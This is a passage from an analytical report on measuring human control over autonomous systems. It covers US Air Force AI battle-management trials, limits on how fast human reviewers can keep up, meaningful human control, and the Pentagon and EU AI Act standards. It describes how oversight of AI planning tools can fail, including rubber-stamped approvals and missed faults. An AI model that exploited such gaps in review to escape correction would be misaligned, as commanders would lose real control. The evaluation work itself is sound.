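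One useful measure is how long autonomous systems take to act on a change of aim. Suppose the staff need five minutes to work out what the new aim requires, the software one minute to replan, an officer four minutes to approve the plan, and the vessels three minutes to receive it and change course. In those 13 minutes, a vessel moving at 20 knots travels 4.3 nautical miles under the old orders. An evaluator who tested only the link to the vessels would measure just three of those minutes.

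### How commanders control people

Commanders have always had to control forces without directing every move. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe the practices that give Army commanders "acceptable, albeit not absolute" control. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission, the commander's intent and their own tasks so the commander can correct misunderstandings before anyone moves. In a back briefing, they explain their detailed plans, including routes, timings, risks and the resources they still need.

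During the operation, commanders rely on reports from their units and on a common operating picture, a shared display that gives several headquarters the same information. Staffs also train together, as in the Army's Warfighter exercises, where they run a simulated battle against a live opponent who is free to surprise them.

Madison and colleagues illustrate these practices with battles in which the practices broke down. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and an American A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked a Marine unit. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, British forces struggled to judge their progress because of poor communications and confusion on the battlefield. These examples show what the practices are for, but they are weak evidence of how much the practices help, because battles go wrong for many reasons and Madison and colleagues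 do not compare these battles with similar ones in which the briefings took place.

Evaluators can still turn the practices into tests for a headquarters that uses planning software:

| Existing practice | What the commander gains | Possible test with planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation briefing | Evidence that subordinates understood the aim | Count how many of the commander's conditions the proposed plan meets |
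| Back briefing | A chance to find weaknesses before the plan starts | Plant a fault in a plan and record whether the staff find it |
| Reports and shared display | Knowledge of progress | Make one report contradict the display and record who notices |
| Staff exercise | Practice in working as a team | Change the aim halfway through and time the change until the vehicles respond |

In the first test, the evaluator should score the plan and ignore how well the software paraphrases the order, because a language model can restate an aim fluently and still propose a plan that violates it. For example, it might repeat that the vessels must not disrupt civilian traffic and then station one in the shipping lane.

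Madison and colleagues worry that AI could reduce people in a headquarters to supervising its outputs without understanding them or being able to intervene. Their paper offers an argument but no experiment. The planted fault listed in the table would test for this problem directly.

### Dstl's measures and the 2011 trial

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has several measures for human-machine teams in command and control. One of them, CAPTEAM, uses ratings of effort and reward around mission-critical decisions. It helps to concentrate on these decisions because an average over all decisions can hide poor help with the critical ones. If a commander rates the machine's help at 6 out of 7 for 48 decisions but at 1 for the two that decide the mission, the average is still 5.8.

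Dstl's other measures are a seven-part scale for trustworthiness, a maturity model that runs from level 0 to level 6, a matrix of risks to the mission, and REMEDE, which scores the exchange between human and machine. Scoring the parts of trustworthiness separately is useful because a planning tool may be accurate in familiar conditions but give no warning when they become unfamiliar. A single maturity level has the same drawback as a level of automation, since two teams at the same level may differ in whatever matters most for the task. Risk matrices also lose detail, since two hazards in a box that covers likelihoods of 1 to 10 per cent can differ tenfold in likelihood.

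In a 2011 trial of the Dstl approach, situation awareness and decision quality correlated with the probability of mission success, but workload did not. The strength of this evidence depends on how the probability was estimated. It would be independent of the ratings if evaluators replayed each decision in many simulated missions and counted the successes. But the people who rated awareness and decisions may also have estimated the chance of success, in which case the correlation could reflect their own judgments.

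A simple model shows how. Suppose a rater forms a general impression h of how well a team is doing, and this impression affects two ratings:

awareness rating = a + h, success estimate = s + h,

where a and s are the rater's specific judgments about each. If a, s and h are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the two ratings is

var(h) / (var(a) + var(h)) = 1/2.

The ratings correlate at 0.5 even though the specific judgments are unrelated. This effect would probably be much weaker for workload, because a rater who thinks a team is doing well has no obvious reason to rate it as more or less busy. Shared raters could therefore produce the same pattern as the 2011 trial.

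The pattern may equally be real. A team that understands the situation should make better decisions. Workload may also matter a great deal despite the lack of a link, because a linear correlation can be close to zero if teams do badly both when they have too little to do and when they have too much. Unless the estimates of success came from a separate source, the trial is a reason to measure awareness and decision quality, but not evidence that either predicts success.

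To validate REMEDE, evaluators would have to score the exchanges in one set of missions and show that the scores predict something they measured separately, such as how many planted faults the team corrected. They would also need two raters to score the same exchanges independently. A link between awareness and success would not validate REMEDE. The number of messages would be a poor substitute for the scores, because a staff officer and a planning tool may exchange many messages without discussing the one assumption that makes the plan unsafe.

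### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run a more recent series of trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The trials are part of its Advanced Battle Management System, which is meant to connect Air Force and Space Force operations. *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* (Edwards, 2025) states that the purpose of the first trial was to let military personnel and software developers build prototypes that speed up decisions in battle management. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

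The second experiment took place in Las Vegas in July 2025. Six industry teams and one military team built tools to match weapons to targets that others had already identified. The developers first watched crews work without software, then designed and refined their tools over two weeks. The final demonstrations compared the speed, number and quality of solutions people produced with and without the tools.

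According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

That is about 300 solutions per problem. A crew with an hour for all 20 problems has three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds per solution, so it cannot look at more than a few. The crew doesn't need to read them all if the software ranks them well, but then the ranking determines which solutions a person sees. Evaluators would have to test the ranking as carefully as the solutions, for example by checking how often it puts an unsound solution first.

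The Department of War also reports that one change to a tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. If such a tool produced 6,000 options, 1,800 would be invalid before the change and fewer than 600 after it, which is still far more than a crew could find by reading the options.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, the software had the harder task of proposing courses of action, which are sequences of steps to achieve a commander's aim. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem, which included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift.

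In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports for the Air Force that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software could generate a course of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of those from the best tool met the same standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, put the gain in speed at up to 90 per cent.

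Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and imposed time pressure. Most participants knew air operations but also had to deal with ships and electronic warfare, and one had only two years' training. The participants also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and performance data.

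People and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. People had to absorb these unfamiliar documents under pressure, and they forgot or misremembered some of the information. The company behind the best tool had first put all the data into a consistent form and translated the written guidance for its software, so the comparison partly reflected this difference in preparation.

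The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for people in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the results exaggerates its quality. If six tools each had a true validity of 80 per cent and judges scored 20 options from each, the best would score about 91 per cent on average by luck alone. That 11-point difference is too small to explain a 49-point gap, so the best tool very probably did better than the participants on these problems. It is much less clear how far it would beat an experienced staff working with familiar data.

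Ohlund reported no hallucinations (invented outputs) in the third experiment. Breaking Defense contrasts this with other Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Subtle errors matter more for control than absurd ones, because an officer can reject an absurd plan at a glance.

Weather caused a lot of trouble in Melbourne, but the simulation could not fully represent it. It affected the experiment only when the organisers announced an effect, such as a closed airfield or a delay. The experiment can therefore show whether a crew changes its plan after hearing about the weather, but not whether the crew or the software would have noticed the change without an announcement.

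### Later experiments, and what they measured

In a two-week experiment called MASH in May 2026, the Air Force combined three functions: identifying potential targets, choosing the means to deal with them, and generating courses of action. 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, quotes a captain who said a team using the tools could finish five or six tasks an hour instead of one. A separate coordination tool let the companies' programs work together. Members of the Space Force gave the developers immediate feedback on the tools' reasoning and limits. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) also reports faster decisions and better teaming.

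The captain's estimate describes one team's experience and does not include how many of the tasks were done well. It also does not show whether the team's control improved or worsened. A team that finishes a task in 10 minutes instead of 60 could spend the other 50 checking the plan. If it takes on five more tasks instead, each of the six gets only 10 minutes of attention.

Another DASH followed in July 2026. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. A Space Force member led the crew, which worked with Air Force battle managers and software developers. According to Henley (2026), the crew helped validate a faster way of acquiring software, which Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes as a model in which the government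 owns the tools. A better way to acquire software does not show whether a commander can control what the software recommends.

The published DASH results mostly measure output. A corresponding measure of control exists for each of them:

| Published measure | Measure of control |
|---|---|
| Time to generate an option | Time until an officer finds a fault and the corrected order takes effect |
| Number of options | Number that officers examined before they chose one |
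| Share of options that are sound | Share of unsound options that officers rejected |
| Operators' growing trust | Whether trust fell when the software entered conditions it handled badly |

The last row concerns the third experiment, where operators were sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This sounds like sensible reliance, because Nguyen expected to improve the plans. But the operators' growing trust was calibrated only if the tools were reliable enough to justify it. To check this, the evaluators would need to know which outputs the participants accepted and rejected.

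The figures on soundness have a similar limitation, because a crew that approved every proposal from the best tool would have sound plans 97 per cent of the time without exercising any judgment. To measure what people add, evaluators could give similar problems to people alone, software alone, and people with software, and ask judges to score the plans without knowing which group produced them. If 97 per cent of plans were sound with software alone and 99 per cent with crews using the software, the crews would have cut the share of unsound plans by two thirds. If both scored 97 per cent, the crews' approval would have made no measurable difference to soundness.

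People who produce a sound plan only 48 per cent of the time may also struggle to recognise an unsound one, especially when they do not know the weapons involved. But finding a fault is often easier than making a plan. The third experiment's published results do not show which is true of battle managers. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teaming in the second experiment, but the Department of War's article gives no figures for workload or teaming.

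Generating options faster also shortens only part of the process. In the Air Force's model of battle management, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If the whole process took two hours and this step fell from 19 minutes to one, the total would fall by 18 minutes, or 15 per cent. Automating most of the other steps as well would save far more time, and human review would then take up a larger share of what remained.

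### Teams with several aircraft and vessels

When several people share several machines, scores for individuals can miss problems in how the team divides its attention. For example, three operators may all see an alert from an aircraft and each expect another to answer it. Averaging the scores can also hide overload. If the three operators have workload scores of 20, 40 and 90 out of 100, their average of 50 looks comfortable even though one of them is badly overloaded.

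*Team Metrics* (2024), a paper on several people controlling several unmanned aircraft, calls for distributed measures of teaming, coordination and readiness. The aim is to maintain adequate oversight of the autonomous systems when some decisions are made centrally and others locally. For the three operators, an evaluator might record how long it takes someone to take responsibility for each alert, how often two people send conflicting commands to one aircraft, and whether an operator with time to spare takes over work from an overloaded one.

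Averages over a whole mission summarise these measures poorly because they can hide brief problems, such as two minutes in a four-hour mission when no one was responsible for an aircraft. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors* notes that time affects communication, trust calibration, resilience and the allocation of control, but that methods for analysing how teams change over time remain limited. Evaluators can still keep a timed record of who was responsible for each aircraft, which would show such gaps.

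Naval vessels add longer delegations. Tate, Purvis and colleagues, from Dstl and two British companies, expect more diverse threats to increase the volume and speed of data that commanders must deal with. They argue that this inevitably leads armed forces to consider more automation across command and control. A commander who delegates to a machine for hours has to settle more than its level of automation. The order below is invented, for the six vessels that guard the disabled ship:

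| Part of the delegation | Order to the vessels | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep unknown boats two nautical miles from the ship | Whether the vessels' movements serve this aim |
| Limits | Stay out of the shipping lane; use no force | Whether a vessel stops at a limit when the task would take it further |
| Duration | Until the tug arrives or 18:00, whichever is earlier | Whether the authority ends on time, even without a radio link |
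| Reporting | Report any boat that ignores two radio calls | Whether the report reaches someone who can act on it |
| Withdrawal | The watch officer or the commander may recall the vessels | Whether either can do so when the other is unavailable |

The commander might delegate the order to each vessel separately, to a lead vessel that directs the other five, or to two officers who each supervise three. With a lead vessel, the commander needs to send only one order, but a fault in that vessel affects all six. Two officers would each have fewer vessels to watch, but a vessel that passes from one officer's area to the other's may go unsupervised.

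An evaluator could test each pattern of delegation by sending a boat across the boundary between areas, disabling the lead vessel, or changing the aim while the commander is unreachable. These perturbations test the whole chain. The same vessels may pass under one pattern and fail under another, so the navy could not determine which delegation is safe by testing the vessels alone.

### Whether review can keep pace

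The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, took up the question of human review at a hearing on 16 September 2026. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, covers decision-support software as well as autonomous targeting tools. The witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it does harm. She said that AI has cut decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information,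 time or ability to challenge the system.

This expert testimony does not measure how often reviewers fail, but one part of it is easy to check. If recommendations arrive at a rate of λ per hour and a proper review takes r hours, a headquarters needs more than λr reviewers to keep up. With 20 recommendations an hour and four minutes per review, λr = 20 × 4/60 = 1.33, so one reviewer is too few.

That reviewer can properly check 15 recommendations an hour, but 20 arrive. After three hours, 15 would be waiting, and a new one would wait an hour for review. The reviewer will more likely speed up and spend three minutes on each. The log would then show 20 approvals an hour and no delay, although every review was too short.

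Adding a second reviewer raises the headquarters' capacity from 15 to 30 recommendations an hour if the two divide the work, but capacity stays at 15 if the second checks everything after the first. The second check may catch more errors, but only if it is independent. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of unsound recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 4 per cent. If the second reviewer trusts the first's judgement, 20 per cent still get through.

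Faster software could give officers more time for review by preparing the evidence for each recommendation or by flagging the few that need the most thought. To find out whether it does, evaluators could give officers five, ten and 20 recommendations an hour in a simulation, with ten unsound ones planted at each rate over several sessions. Suppose the officers reject nine of the ten at each of the two slower rates but only four at 20 an hour. The headquarters would need to slow the software to ten an hour or add reviewers, even if nearly all of the software's recommendations were sound.

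## Meaningful human control as a criterion

An officer with time to review every recommendation may still lack the kind of control that law and ethics require. For example, the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could have held fire, but it had little means of checking whether the computer was right to classify the aircraft as a missile. Other people had written the overly broad criteria behind that classification.

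The law of war requires anyone who decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A crew that can stop a launch but cannot check the system's classification of the target will struggle to do this. It also seems unfair to blame a crew for an error it could hardly recognise, yet the engineers and commanders who shaped the system never decided to fire on that aircraft. Philosophers call this difficulty in assigning blame a responsibility gap.

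Meaningful human control requires people to understand, influence and answer for what an autonomous system does, which takes more than a display and a stop button. One of five experts Verhagen brought together to discuss the idea said that an operator with the ability and authority to intervene has control, but not necessarily meaningful control.

### From the weapons debate to tracking and tracing

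The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Governments broadly accept the goal but have never agreed on a definition. This vagueness may have helped the term spread, because people who disagreed about a ban could all support it.

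In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of meaningful human control. They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would have braked if a child had been in the way is responsible for driving on, but a driver having a seizure is not.

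Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility into two conditions for meaningful human control of autonomous systems. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

Tracking is different from obedience. Suppose a drone searching for a missing walker detects someone waving just outside its assigned strip. The operator wants the walker found and drew the strips only to divide the work. If the drone continues along its strip, it has followed its instructions but has not tracked the operator's reasons. Tracing fails if nobody who is responsible for the search also knows how the drone recognises people, for example because only the manufacturer knows this.

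Verhagen considers an objection to tracking. If a child in the road is a reason to brake, it is a reason for everyone, including the car's driver, its maker and passers-by. The car's braking therefore doesn't show which of them is in control. On this view, only tracing can determine who is responsible. That seems right about blame, but tracking still matters for judging the system, because a car that doesn't brake for the child is unacceptable even if someone is prepared to take responsibility for it.

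Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later derived four properties from the two conditions to give engineers something more concrete. The last column applies each property to a familiar failure.

| Property | Requirement | A case in which it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Designers define where, and within which moral limits, the system may act, and keep it there | Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but friendly aircraft filled the sky |
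| Shared representations | People and system have compatible pictures of each other and the situation | The officer who readied the launchers did not have in mind that they would fire automatically |
| Ability and authority | People can change what the system does, and have the right to | Scientists in the desert could not overrule their robot |
| Link to a responsible person | Someone connected to the system's actions is aware of being responsible for them | The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado followed its rules, while the people who set the criteria were elsewhere |

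The second and third properties overlap with observability, predictability and directability. The first and fourth add something new because they require an evaluator to examine who set the limits and who will answer for the result, which the operator's screen doesn't show.

### Looking beyond the operator

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) sets out nine principles and a framework for applying them to any autonomous system. The framework sorts people by their distance from the machine. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers, manufacturers and trainers, and then by regulators, governments and society. The closest group influences the machine within moments, through their plans and intentions, while the others influence it over months or years, through design, training and law.

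An evaluator first identifies the parts of the system, then the people close to it and the people further away. The evaluator then traces the chain of control to someone with enough knowledge and ability to act, and finally examines how the machine's behavior reflects human reasons. The framework also covers learning, by users as they gain experience or by designers and regulators who change the system after a failure.

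Applied to the Tempe crash, the method would start with the operator, who was looking at her phone. It would then lead to the engineers who delayed emergency braking by a second and the managers who reduced the crew from two people to one. A test of the operator's reactions would not have revealed either decision.

Calvert collected no data and set no pass mark. He acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because the relevant reasons have to be worked out for each system. The framework is therefore more useful for identifying the people an evaluator should examine than for measuring how much control they have.

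### Scoring control over a firefighting robot

Calvert and colleagues had earlier proposed a method for scoring tracing, called the cascade approach. Raters use a six-point scale to judge four aspects: who exerts operational control, how involved the person is, how well the person can understand and interact with the machine, and how well the person understands their moral responsibility. The score for the first aspect is the higher of the human's and the machine's scores. After that, the lowest score so far carries forward, so a high score on one aspect cannot make up for a low score on another.

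Verhagen illustrates this with two imagined operators of a firefighting robot:

| Aspect | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control (human, robot) | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Involvement | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding of the robot | 4 | 2 |
| Interaction with the robot | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | 4 | 2 |
| Final score | 0 | 2 |

The overloaded operator scores lower but may be easier to help, because only one aspect needs to improve. The five experts therefore wanted to see every score, not just the final one. They also rejected a minimum score for sufficient control, because they saw control as a matter of degree and the ratings as subjective. That view is reasonable for comparing designs, but a regulator who has to approve or refuse a system needs a threshold.

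Verhagen proposed replacing some of the ratings with tests. The robot in this work makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones, such as whether to send firefighters into a dangerous building, to the operator. If it wrongly keeps a sensitive decision, the operator should take it back. The hit rate is the share of these wrongly kept decisions that the operator takes back.

Unnecessary interventions also matter, although the experts thought that misses mattered much more. Suppose the robot keeps 50 decisions, ten of them sensitive. An operator who takes back all 50 has a perfect hit rate, but only 20 per cent of the interventions were needed and the robot has saved no work. On a busier day, the 40 unnecessary interventions could cause the operator to miss a necessary one.

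Verhagen then ran an experiment in which 72 people, mostly young and highly educated, each supervised two simulated robots. The robots estimated the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6, using features such as the number of victims and the time before the building might collapse. The more cautious robot handed decisions that scored above 3.5 to the participant, and the more autonomous one handed over only those above 5. Participants could reassign any decision. Depending on their group, they saw the features behind the estimate, the possible consequences of each option, or no further explanation.

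The control score was the lowest of five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

control = min(a, b, c, d, e),

where a is the participant's own sense of control, b is awareness of the situation, c is understanding of the robot, d is the share of correct interventions and e is acceptance of moral responsibility. Two questionnaires supplied a and e, questions during pauses supplied b and c, and the software logged d.

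The average score was 51 per cent with the cautious robot and 47 per cent with the autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference to the score, but people who saw the possible consequences took more decisions back, which suggests that this explanation changed their behaviour without improving their weakest measure. The weakest measure was most often understanding of the robot.

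Part of the gap between the robots comes from the scoring. The cautious robot never kept a decision with an estimate above 3.5, so a participant who left it alone could not miss one. Leaving the autonomous robot alone counted as a mistake whenever the estimate was above 4.1. Handing over more decisions is a legitimate way to keep people in control, but it means the gap reflects the robots' settings as well as what participants did. The minimum also treats half marks on a quiz as equal to a middling answer on a questionnaire, though nobody has shown that these represent the same amount of control.

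Participants working with the autonomous robot took back only 27 per cent of the decisions that, by Verhagen's standard, they should have taken back. Only 53 per cent of participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one left 71 per cent of decisions to people and the other left 19 per cent. Operators may therefore not notice how much they have delegated.

### Drivers' behaviour and their sense of control

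George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested whether an evaluator can infer a driver's sense of control from their behaviour. If so, a car's records could replace some questionnaires. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. They wore a virtual reality headset and steered along a country road with traffic in both directions. The car held its speed at 50 kilometres an hour, and the drivers had no pedals.

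Each driver completed one manual run and eight automated runs, four in each of two control modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than a small force, and gradually resumed when the driver let go. During every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash.

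The researchers expected shared control to keep drivers more engaged. Four of their eight predictions about behaviour held:

| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | Shorter |
| Greatest steering force used by the driver | Lower | Lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Longer |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | Higher |
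| Conflict between the driver's and the car's steering forces | Lower | No clear difference |
| Rate of steering reversals | Lower | No clear difference |
| Jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changed | Lower | No clear difference |
| Deviation from the automation's path | Greater | No clear difference |

Some of the difference in reaction time and takeovers may arise because the researchers detected a driver's intervention differently in each mode. They looked for the moment when the two steering forces came into conflict under shared control, and the moment when the driver's force made the automation give way under traded control.

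After each run, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". Other statements covered whether the car understood the driver, whether the driver understood the car, whether they worked together, and whether the driver felt responsible. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the behavioural measures but found only one of them, which was that drivers felt less understood by the car when its steering force conflicted more with theirs.

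With 15 tests at the usual 5 per cent level, there is about a 54 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of at least one false positive if no links exist and the tests are independent. The link with steering conflict is probably not a false positive, because its p-value of 0.001 is below even the strict threshold of 0.0033 (0.05/15). But this one confirmed link concerns drivers' feeling that the car understood them, and the car followed a recorded path and did not adapt to them at all.

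A second link was significant, but contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control (p = 0.014). George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may give a stronger feeling of having acted. The result does not pass the strict threshold, so it may be chance. If real, it is a serious problem for questionnaires, because drivers who react later have less time to avoid a crash.

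The sample of 24 is small, so the other 13 links may exist but be too weak to detect. For now, the experiment gives evaluators little reason to infer a driver's sense of control from these measures, or to treat that sense as proof of control. Takeover times are not enough to establish control either, because a quick response does not show that the driver understood the car or could fairly be held responsible for it. The experiment also did not test the first property or whether others could trace responsibility after a crash.

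### Effective control

Some researchers in the NATO community pair meaningful control with effective control. According to Liu and Xu, a 2019 paper by Boardman and Butcher defines meaningful control as the capacity to make informed choices in time to influence the system and so achieve a desired result or limit harm, now or in the future. A naval watch officer who understands a vessel's mistake but sends the correction too late does not have meaningful control in this sense, and neither does one who stops vessels at random without understanding what they are doing.

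This version is easier to test, because an evaluator can check what the person knew and whether the command arrived in time. Armed forces may object that waiting for an informed choice makes a weapon less effective in combat. A possible reply is that the definition covers future harm, so it allows people to make some choices before the mission. The definition is less specific about who is accountable for the outcome, so an evaluator would still need the tracing condition.

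### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing control with command. In mission command, which many Western armed forces say they practise, a commander states the purpose, limits and desired outcome and lets subordinates choose the method. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat autonomous systems similarly. They argue that an enemy can jam a link that human control depends on, and that direct control gives up the speed that armed forces buy these machines for.

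Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed directives modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record their wishes about future treatment. A commander would specify beforehand what a system may do in a range of scenarios.

Defenders of control can reply that it never had to be continuous. Merel Ekelhof, whom Calvert cites, likewise argues that military control is already spread across many people and need not involve a direct link to the weapon. Much of the dispute is about what counts as control, because Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight and intervention by a human operator, which is much narrower than tracking and tracing.

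The two sides differ more on what happens when the directive no longer fits the situation. A good human subordinate can recognise that an order has stopped serving its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues themselves compare mission command with machine abilities and find that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding, intent and initiative apply only in part. They reply, however, that a commander can develop confidence in a machine that has proved reliable, and that safeguards must cover its design, testing and use.

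An evaluator could test whether autonomous vessels follow their commander's intent as well as the literal directive. Suppose six vessels guard a disabled ship and have orders to keep unknown boats two nautical miles away. The evaluator would cut the radio link, then send in a lifeboat that is full of survivors and cannot answer calls. A vessel that blocks the lifeboat has followed the directive but not the commander's intent. If the designers had foreseen the lifeboat, the evaluator would need a case they had not foreseen.

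### Whether the term is too vague to test

The United States has criticised the term "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. Horowitz and Scharre similarly objected in 2015 to its continued use without consensus or a clear way to apply it. Calvert replies that its breadth is a strength, because it allows a more comprehensive approach than narrower concepts do.

Parts of the idea of meaningful human control are already specific. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on Ekelhof and Eklund, list four elements that existing definitions share: training and clear information for the operator, a way to intervene and enough time to use it, system behaviour that extensive testing has shown to be predictable and reliable, and accountability throughout the system's life. Evaluators can measure the first three with methods developed for other purposes. To assess the fourth, they must examine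 records and interview the people who approved the system.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous systems, prefers certification. She argues that because people make mistakes with automation, authorities should certify machines for tasks at which the machines do better. Calvert answers that certification is itself a form of distant human control. But if every human contribution counts as control, no system can fail the criterion. Under the tracing condition, certification would count only if the certifiers understood the system's limits and accepted responsibility for approving it. Certification is also difficult in practice because engineers have no established way to show that a machine will outperform people in changing surroundings.

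### What official standards ask for

The Pentagon avoids the term "meaningful human control". Its Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no fixed level, and judgment does not have to mean manual control of the weapon. Trained operators must, however, be able to understand the interface and activate or deactivate functions. A system that cannot keep an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or seek further input.

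The directive that Hepworth and colleagues cite was last fully updated in 2023. In July 2026, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still calling for the definitions to be updated, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress has meanwhile considered its own rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, though the provision is not binding unless Congress enacts it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on the subject.

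The UN's expert group has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments decided in November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Until there is a text, evaluators can only test against the group's phrase, which at least requires a state to specify the context.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of the three. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves cars and unmanned aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, so Article 14 is more of a model than a direct requirement for most of the machines discussed here.

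| Standard | What an evaluator could test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Whether operators can explain why an attack is justified, and whether the weapon stops or asks when it would exceed the intended time or area | How much judgment is appropriate |
| UN expert group's phrase | Whether people keep enough judgement and control at the edges of the stated context, such as its longest mission or most crowded area | The content and legal force of the rules |
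| Article 14 | Whether overseers find planted errors, reject wrong outputs and bring the system to a safe state | How many failures are acceptable |

Evaluators should take particular care when assessing whether an overseer is aware of over-reliance, because an overseer may explain the danger perfectly in an interview and then accept eight of ten dangerous routes. The evaluator should therefore count how many such routes the overseer accepts, as well as ask questions. Evaluators should also test the stop function in realistic conditions, because a drone that halts in strong wind is not in a safe state.

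The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which gives companies more time to prepare for these tests. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

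## Combining the measures into a verdict

Even the most detailed official standards don't specify how many failures are acceptable. After measuring what operators see, how quickly they redirect the system, how well they judge when to rely on it and how they cope with surprises, an evaluator must still decide whether to field, restrict or reject the system. The results may conflict. If a drone system has an excellent display but a slow stop command, the evaluator must decide whether the display can make up for the slow command at all.

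### What a successful mission can hide

The simplest verdict depends only on whether the mission succeeded. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) argues that such a verdict misses weaknesses in how people and machines work together. The briefing, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, sorts measures into capability (what each party brings to the test), interaction (how they work together during it) and performance (the outcome).

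| | Capability | Interaction | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Training, mission knowledge, physical fitness | Attention, workload, trust | Quality of decisions, errors, timeliness |
| Machine | Sensors, software, programmed mission knowledge | Monitoring of threats, use of power and processing | Quality of decisions, errors, timeliness |
| Team | Compatible knowledge of the mission, clear roles | Shared attention, transfer of work, intervention | Joint decisions, task success, efficiency |

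In one example, a drone looks for survivors in a collapsed building and alerts a ground robot, which pulls each survivor out and takes them to a human medic. Even if everyone survives, the evaluator does not know how the drone chose where to search, or whether the team would have reached the most seriously injured people first. The drone may also have used so much power on its sensors that it could not have helped with anything else.

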